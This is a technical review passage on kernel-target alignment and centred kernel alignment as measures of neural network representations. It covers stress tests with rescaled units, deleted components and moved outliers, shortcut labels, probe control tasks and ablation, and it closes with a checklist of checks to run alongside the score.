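Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, built a target kernel from distances. They trained a three-layer transformer to read a record of exploration in an unfamiliar environment and then choose the best move towards a reward. Its weights stay fixed in the new environment, so anything it learns there must be in its activations. The environments were five-by-five grids and tree-shaped mazes with up to 127 locations.

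The target kernel for each pair of locations was γ^D, where D is the number of moves between them and γ is a constant below 1. Fang and Rajan used centred alignment to compare it with the linear kernel of the activations for the transformer's current location. They chose the γ that gave the highest alignment overall, 0.8 for grids and 0.6 for mazes, so the absolute scores are biased somewhat upward.

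In 100 new grids, alignment rose as the transformer read a longer record, and it was highest in the second layer. The rise is more informative than the level because the input vectors were already more similar for nearby locations, which is probably why Fang and Rajan plotted the alignment of the raw inputs as a baseline. They did not test whether alignment predicts how well the transformer navigates. But when they blocked the second layer's access to memories of places near the current location or the goal, the transformer chose worse moves, which suggests that this layer works out the direction of the goal.

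Alignment was lower in the mazes, where the score was also misleading. Removing all information about rewards changed the score considerably, but plots of the leading principal components still showed the same branching arrangement. Fang and Rajan conclude that the measure is "likely still imperfect" and that mazes need other metrics.

The target kernel may be part of the problem. With γ = 0.6, the target similarity is 0.002 for two dead ends in opposite halves of the full maze, which are 12 moves apart, and 0.006 for two in the same half but different quarters, which are 10 moves apart. Both values are close to zero, so for these pairs the target barely reflects the division into halves, which is the structure the plots show most clearly.

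A target can also come from the network's own mistakes. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, took the error that the fully trained network makes on each input and asked how visible this difficulty was in the last hidden layer during training. Their score is

A = eᵀK_c e / (‖e‖² tr K),

where e is the vector of errors after subtracting their mean and K is the linear kernel. Dividing by the trace makes this a version of alignment with the nuclear norm, so it gives roughly the share of the layer's variation that goes with difficulty.

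The study trained five networks on each of three tasks: estimating which way a surface faces at each pixel, sorting photographs into 100 classes, and filling in a missing part of an image. For comparison, it fitted a linear probe to predict difficulty and measured the squared correlation between its predictions and the true values on held-out data.

| Task | Alignment with difficulty, before and after training | Squared correlation of the linear probe, before and after |
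|---|---|---|
| Surface direction | 2.4% → 3.1% | 9% → 19% |
| Classification | 0.25% → 0.24% | 1% → 19% |
| Filling in images | 0.06% → 0.45% | 6% → 20% |

In classification, the trained network's alignment was no higher than the untrained baseline's, although training raised the network's accuracy from 1 to 71 percent. The probe predicted difficulty far better after training, so information about difficulty had become easier to decode without becoming more prominent, as with the hard feature in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. For surface direction, the increase in alignment varied considerably across the five networks (mean 0.7 points, standard deviation 0.5).

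Chandrasekhar and Melnyk describe their alignment scores as diagnostic, not predictive. In one related test of prediction, they used single random directions in the layer, which they fixed before training. After calibration on separate data, the position of a new input along one such direction explained on average 6.4 percent of the variance in difficulty for surface direction, 0.5 percent for filling in images and none for classification.

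They also repeated the analysis after removing the directions that the output layer uses and scaling the remaining vectors to equal length. For surface direction, alignment stayed at about 1.6 percent throughout training. For filling in images, it rose from 0.06 to 0.94 percent, so activations in directions that don't affect the output came to reflect which patches the network would get wrong.

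## Stress tests: when the score and the representation come apart

A layer's alignment score can change greatly while the network's outputs stay exactly the same, or stay almost constant while the layer loses much of its label information. Researchers have constructed examples of both. Most of their tests use centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare two layers with each other, not a layer with its labels. The formula is the same, but a change that greatly alters one score may not affect the other, so one has to rederive each result for labels.

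### Rescaling units

*Contravariance Theory* constructs two networks, A and B, that compute the same function from the same two hidden units. A has M copies of the first unit and one copy of the second, while B has one copy of the first and M of the second. Each network splits a unit's outgoing weight equally among its copies, so the next layer receives identical inputs. Let q_1 and q_2 be the two units' contributions to the centred Gram matrix, scaled to length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Then

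K_A = M q_1 + q_2 and K_B = q_1 + M q_2,

and the CKA between the two layers is 2M/(M² + 1). That is 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100. Rectifier networks don't even need the copies. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by √M and dividing its outgoing weights by √M has the same effect on the Gram matrix and leaves the output unchanged.

If the first unit carries the label, q_1 is the target kernel scaled to length 1. The alignment with the target is then M/√(M² + 1) in A and 1/√(M² + 1) in B, or 0.995 and 0.10 for M = 10. Both networks give the same answer to every input, and a linear probe is perfect on both, yet these scores suggest that only A has learned the task.

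Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 rectifier units to classify handwritten digits. After training from small initial weights, the hidden layer's Gram matrix clearly reflected the digit classes. They then rescaled units, duplicated them, and added units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. These changes could replace the class structure in the Gram matrix with structure unrelated to the task, without changing the test error.

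One of three ways to address this failure is to use the error curve. With a linear kernel, the curve falls to zero at the first component in A and at the second in B, so the label is fully present in both layers, and only the rank of the component that carries it differs.

Another option is to standardise the layer before computing CKA. *Contravariance Theory* does this by merging copies of the same unit and scaling each distinct unit to the same length. A and B then get identical scores, about 0.71 with the label. But standardising also removes the information about prominence, which the score was meant to measure, so a unit that hardly varies counts as much as any other.

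The paper's third option scales each unit so that its activations and outgoing weights have equal norms. A unit's contribution to the Gram matrix is then proportional to the product of the two norms. Rescaling cannot change this product, and a unit with zero outgoing weight contributes nothing. This seems the best of the three options for measuring what the next layer receives, but the score no longer describes the activations alone.

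Ordinary training probably does not produce such extreme scales. In the linear networks that Shan and Bordelon analysed, gradient descent from small weights keeps neighbouring layers balanced. But a feature can be weak even if nobody rescales it, like the hard feature that Lampinen and colleagues studied. They also compared networks by correlating their tables of pairwise similarities. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features even resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. One reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, and no linear map converts one into another.

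### Deleting components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures detect the loss of information from a layer. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer, one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews and compared the reduced layer with the original. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starts.

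| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None (full layer) | 0% | 80% |
| Weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so CKA did not detect the loss of more than half of the probe's advantage over chance. The Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the rotation that best aligns them. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an 18-layer image classifier and found thresholds of 99 percent for CKA and 90.25 percent for the measure it proposes.

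The cause is the squaring of eigenvalues. The CKA between a layer and a copy that keeps only its first d components is

√(Σ_{i≤d} λ_i² / Σ_i λ_i²),

so a component with a tenth of the leading eigenvalue counts for a hundredth as much under the root. *Geometric Stability* (2026) ran the test in the opposite direction, on an artificial representation whose singular values fall in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Removing just the largest component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.273. By the formula above, removing every component except the largest would leave it at 0.96.

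How deleting a component of a layer affects kernel-target alignment depends on which component carries the label. In the layer for the four photographs where brightness is twice as strong as species, deleting the smaller component removes species entirely and reduces a species classifier to guessing. The CKA with the original layer is still 0.97, but the alignment with species falls from 0.243 to 0.

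Kernel-target alignment fails as a diagnostic when the label is spread over components with large and small eigenvalues. Suppose one component with an eigenvalue of 1 holds 60 percent of the label energy, and 100 components with eigenvalues of 0.01 hold the rest. Deleting the 100 small components lowers the alignment only from 0.601 to 0.600, but it raises the squared error of the best linear predictor from zero to 40 percent of the target's squared length. This would be clear from the error curve, which would level off at 0.4 instead of reaching zero.

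Low sensitivity to small components also has advantages. Canonical correlation detects their loss sooner, but it is also highly sensitive to random differences between training runs. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random starts than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues therefore tested how well each measure tracks differences in probe accuracy. Across layers and random starts, CKA had the highest rank correlation with differences in sentiment accuracy (0.91, against 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for canonical correlation). Across deletions, it had the lowest (0.75, against 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for canonical correlation). The deletion test therefore understates how well CKA compares the layers of a network, which is the usual purpose of a layer-wise diagnostic.

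### Moving a few points

CKA also depends heavily on inputs that lie far from the rest. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when some of a layer's activation vectors all shift by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and the shifted layer approaches

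ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m_S‖² / E‖x‖² · √D,

where ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place (at most half), m_S is their mean, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the centred vectors and D is the layer's effective number of dimensions. Moving a single input is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, so ρ is then 1/n and the limit is close to zero.

Davari and colleagues tested centered kernel alignment (CKA) on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, using the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images. A linear classifier separated the ten classes with about 91 percent accuracy. They then moved the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell quickly towards zero, although the same classifier remained more than 90 percent accurate on both. Moving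 the activation for a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when they moved it much farther.

When the second kernel is built from the labels, the effect of moving one class far from the others depends on the number of classes. With two equally common classes, the Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the centred target kernel, so the alignment rises towards 1. With ten, the alignment approaches 1/3, whatever it was before. A layer that had already separated its classes can therefore gain or lose a lot of alignment just because one class moved.

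Moving a single input can only lower a good score. Suppose 10,000 inputs fall into two equal classes, with one class at +1 and the other at −1 along a single direction. The alignment is then 1. If one input moves 100 units perpendicular to that direction, the alignment falls to 0.71. At 300 units it is 0.11, and as the distance grows it approaches about 0.0001. The outlier has to be about √n times as far away as the class means to have much effect, which explains the long distance in the experiment. Such dominant inputs occur in practice, and Davari and colleagues cite work that traced a striking pattern of similarity between the late layers of large networks to a few of these inputs.

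The outlier affects the error curve much less. It adds a leading component that carries almost no label information and moves the label to second place, so the curve shifts by one step. A Gaussian kernel of fixed width also limits the outlier's effect, because its values never exceed 1 and a single distant input can alter only its own row and column. But a Gaussian kernel does not help when many points move. In a test with two clusters of 10,000 artificial points each, CKA fell below 0.2 with both linear and Gaussian kernels. Only a very narrow Gaussian, with a width of a fifth of the median distance, was unaffected, and Davari and colleagues found that such narrow kernels capture little more than trivial local relationships.

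*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can rank all distances between inputs identically and still fail a CKA criterion, because one stretches large distances more than the other. Measures that compare only each input's nearest neighbours do not have this problem.

Davari and colleagues showed that a network can be deliberately trained to produce almost any pattern of CKA between its layers. They retrained a network to change these CKA values while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy fell from 85.9 percent to 85.5 percent when they made all layers look alike by CKA, and to 85.4 percent when they made all layers look different. They also produced similarity maps shaped like a Christmas tree and a carrot. In the network whose layers looked alike, the retraining had moved part of a single class away from the other images, as the theorem would suggest.

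Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA, and they note that many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied. These transformations are mostly a concern when a network's origin is unknown. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together and being especially cautious with downloaded models.

### Shortcuts and control labels

Even when a layer has not been manipulated, a high score may reflect something other than the intended task. The layer may encode a shortcut, a property that coincides with the label in the available data but not in general. Suppose a two-class task has balanced labels, and a layer encodes only a balanced shortcut that agrees with the label on a fraction p of the inputs. The layer's alignment with the label is then (2p − 1)², which is 0.81 for p = 0.95, although the layer may contain nothing about the intended property. If p = 1, the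 shortcut matches the label on every input, so no calculation on that data can reveal that the intended property is missing.

Ordinary test data can hide large differences between language models. Ding and colleagues used 100 BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning and performed similarly on ordinary test data. On pairs where the two sentences share words but the second does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Many of the models had evidently relied on shared words. Differences between the models' layers, measured by CKA on ordinary sentence pairs, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with differences in accuracy on the difficult pairs, so the layers partly reflected this strategy. On two other sets of difficult sentences, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.12.

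Shortcuts mislead linear probes as easily as they mislead alignment. Probes also learn, so some of their accuracy can come from the probe itself. To measure how much, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task that assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe could learn only by memorising words. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity.

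| Probe and layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The more flexible probe gains 0.1 points of accuracy but can memorise almost anything. Ranking the two ELMo layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reverses their order. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that it makes individual words easier to identify.

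Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are too unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the probe uses a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the layer as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

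Kernel-target alignment fits no parameters, so it needs no control for memorisation by a probe, but how one shuffles the labels still matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate the hidden states that lead a language model to a correct answer from those that do not. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting the position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

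A layer can have a high alignment score for a label because it carries a shortcut that is correlated with that label. In a collection with equal numbers of bright and dark photographs, where 95 percent of the bright ones show cats and 95 percent of the dark ones show dogs, a layer that carries only brightness scores 0.81 for species. Shuffling the labels across the whole collection gives a baseline near zero, so the layer appears to represent species. Shuffling them separately among bright and dark photographs gives exactly 0.81 every time, which shows that the layer contains nothing about species beyond brightness. This test requires knowing the shortcut in advance and having some photographs that break the pattern.

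### Ablation

Researchers usually test whether a network uses the label information in a layer by ablation, which means removing that information while the network runs and measuring the loss of accuracy. The most common form of ablation deletes only the single direction that a linear probe has identified, and Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this does not remove the information. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, deleted the probe's direction and fitted a new probe. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested (for example, 0.987 before deletion and 0.988 after).

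Suppose a layer has activations h = (y, y), where y is the label, and a probe uses only the first unit. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and the label can still be decoded from the second unit. The layer's alignment with the label is 1 before and after the deletion. The network's accuracy may collapse or stay the same, depending on which unit the next layer uses, so neither result shows whether the network needs the label.

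To fix this, Jiang keeps fitting linear probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe can beat chance. Jiang then removes all these directions from the running network and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their relative accuracy in this test, against less than 3 percent for random directions. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, deleting a single direction had lowered performance on the odd-or-even task by only 0.02 percent, while deleting the whole set eliminated almost all of it. The method still misses information that only a nonlinear probe could find.

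In every pretrained model Jiang studied, probe accuracy peaked several blocks after the point where deleting a single direction did the most damage. That damage doesn't establish what the network needs, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that the network solves the task at the layer with the best alignment.

Removing individual units has a related problem, because other units may compensate for the loss. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) examined the channels (filter outputs) of three image classifiers. Before training, channels that captured more input variation also tended to carry more information about the task in two of the networks, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. After training, the average correlation across all three was 0.01. When Safaai and colleagues pruned the networks, a channel's input capture and its overlap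 with other channels were more reliable predictors of whether the network could do without it than its task information was. Removing a unit closely aligned with the label may therefore have little effect, even when the network relies on the signal it carries, because several other units carry the same signal.

### When prominence is the right thing to measure

In most of these tests, a change in the score counts as a fault because the existing network's output stays the same. The change is informative for other purposes, such as choosing a layer on which to train a new predictor. Suppose networks A and B each use two units, with activations of ±√10 in the larger unit and ±1 in the smaller, and the label is in the larger unit in A but the smaller one in B. Predictors trained on a frozen layer learn its larger components faster, so a penalised kernel predictor may need up to ten times as many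 labelled examples with B as with A. The alignment score is 0.995 for A and 0.10 for B, which correctly identifies A's layer as the better starting point.

Noise in the activations has a similar effect. If each unit receives independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that uses the sign of the label unit has an error rate of 0.08 percent in A and 16 percent in B.

Noise in the weights limits how unbalanced a network can become. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that the expected loss under suitably scaled weight noise grows with the squared length of the activations plus the squared length of the outgoing weights. If both squared lengths equal 1 for a unit, multiplying its share of the Gram matrix by ten without changing the output raises its contribution to this sum from 2 to 10.1. Accuracy in their rectifier networks also fell faster under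 weight noise after they rescaled or added units, although duplicating units did less harm because the noise partly averaged out. Where training favours robustness to such noise, the Gram matrix therefore reflects the task and the data more than an arbitrary choice of scale. Some features that the network uses may still not be prominent, since Lampinen and colleagues found that the bias towards easy features generally persists under common forms of regularisation.

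High similarity is also stronger evidence than low similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compared representations using its own similarity measure. As similarity approached 1, so did the probability that two representations supported similar accuracy, but many pairs with low similarity supported similar accuracy too. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) showed that when one network's hidden layer is fed through a linear map into the later layers of another, the kernel alignment between the two layers bounds the extra error, provided the later layers do not amplify small differences too much.

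*Contravariance Theory* proves that when the linear CKA between two layers is nearly perfect, a rotation and one overall rescaling can bring them close together. However, its general bound on the remaining distance shrinks only with the fourth root of 1 − CKA, so raising CKA from 0.99 to 0.9999 reduces the bound by about two thirds. A score of 0.8 or 0.9 therefore guarantees much less than it seems to.

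### Checks to run alongside the score

The following checks begin with the cheapest.

1. Compute the score on inputs held out from training. This catches memorisation, as in networks that align with random training labels, or the network whose training alignment was nearly 1 although it classified only 75.2 percent of test images correctly.
2. Score the same architecture before training. This catches structure that comes from the pixels or the architecture. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a trained network and those of an untrained one, although their filters looked completely different and probes showed that they were not equally useful.
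3. Shuffle the labels many times, first among all inputs and then within groups that share a suspected shortcut. The first shuffle gives the chance level for wide layers and small samples, and the second exposes a layer that carries only the shortcut. If the shortcut and the label always coincide, collect inputs on which they differ.
4. Fit a linear probe, test it on held-out inputs, and plot the error curve. A low alignment score with an accurate probe means that the label is present but not prominent, as after rescaling. A curve that levels off early shows that the leading components carry only part of the label. It is also worth repeating the score without the one percent of inputs furthest from the mean, in case a few outliers determine it.
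5. Before claiming that the network uses the label information, ablate it. Fit a new probe afterwards to confirm that the information is gone, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting equally many random directions. This catches a label that the layer contains but the network does not need.
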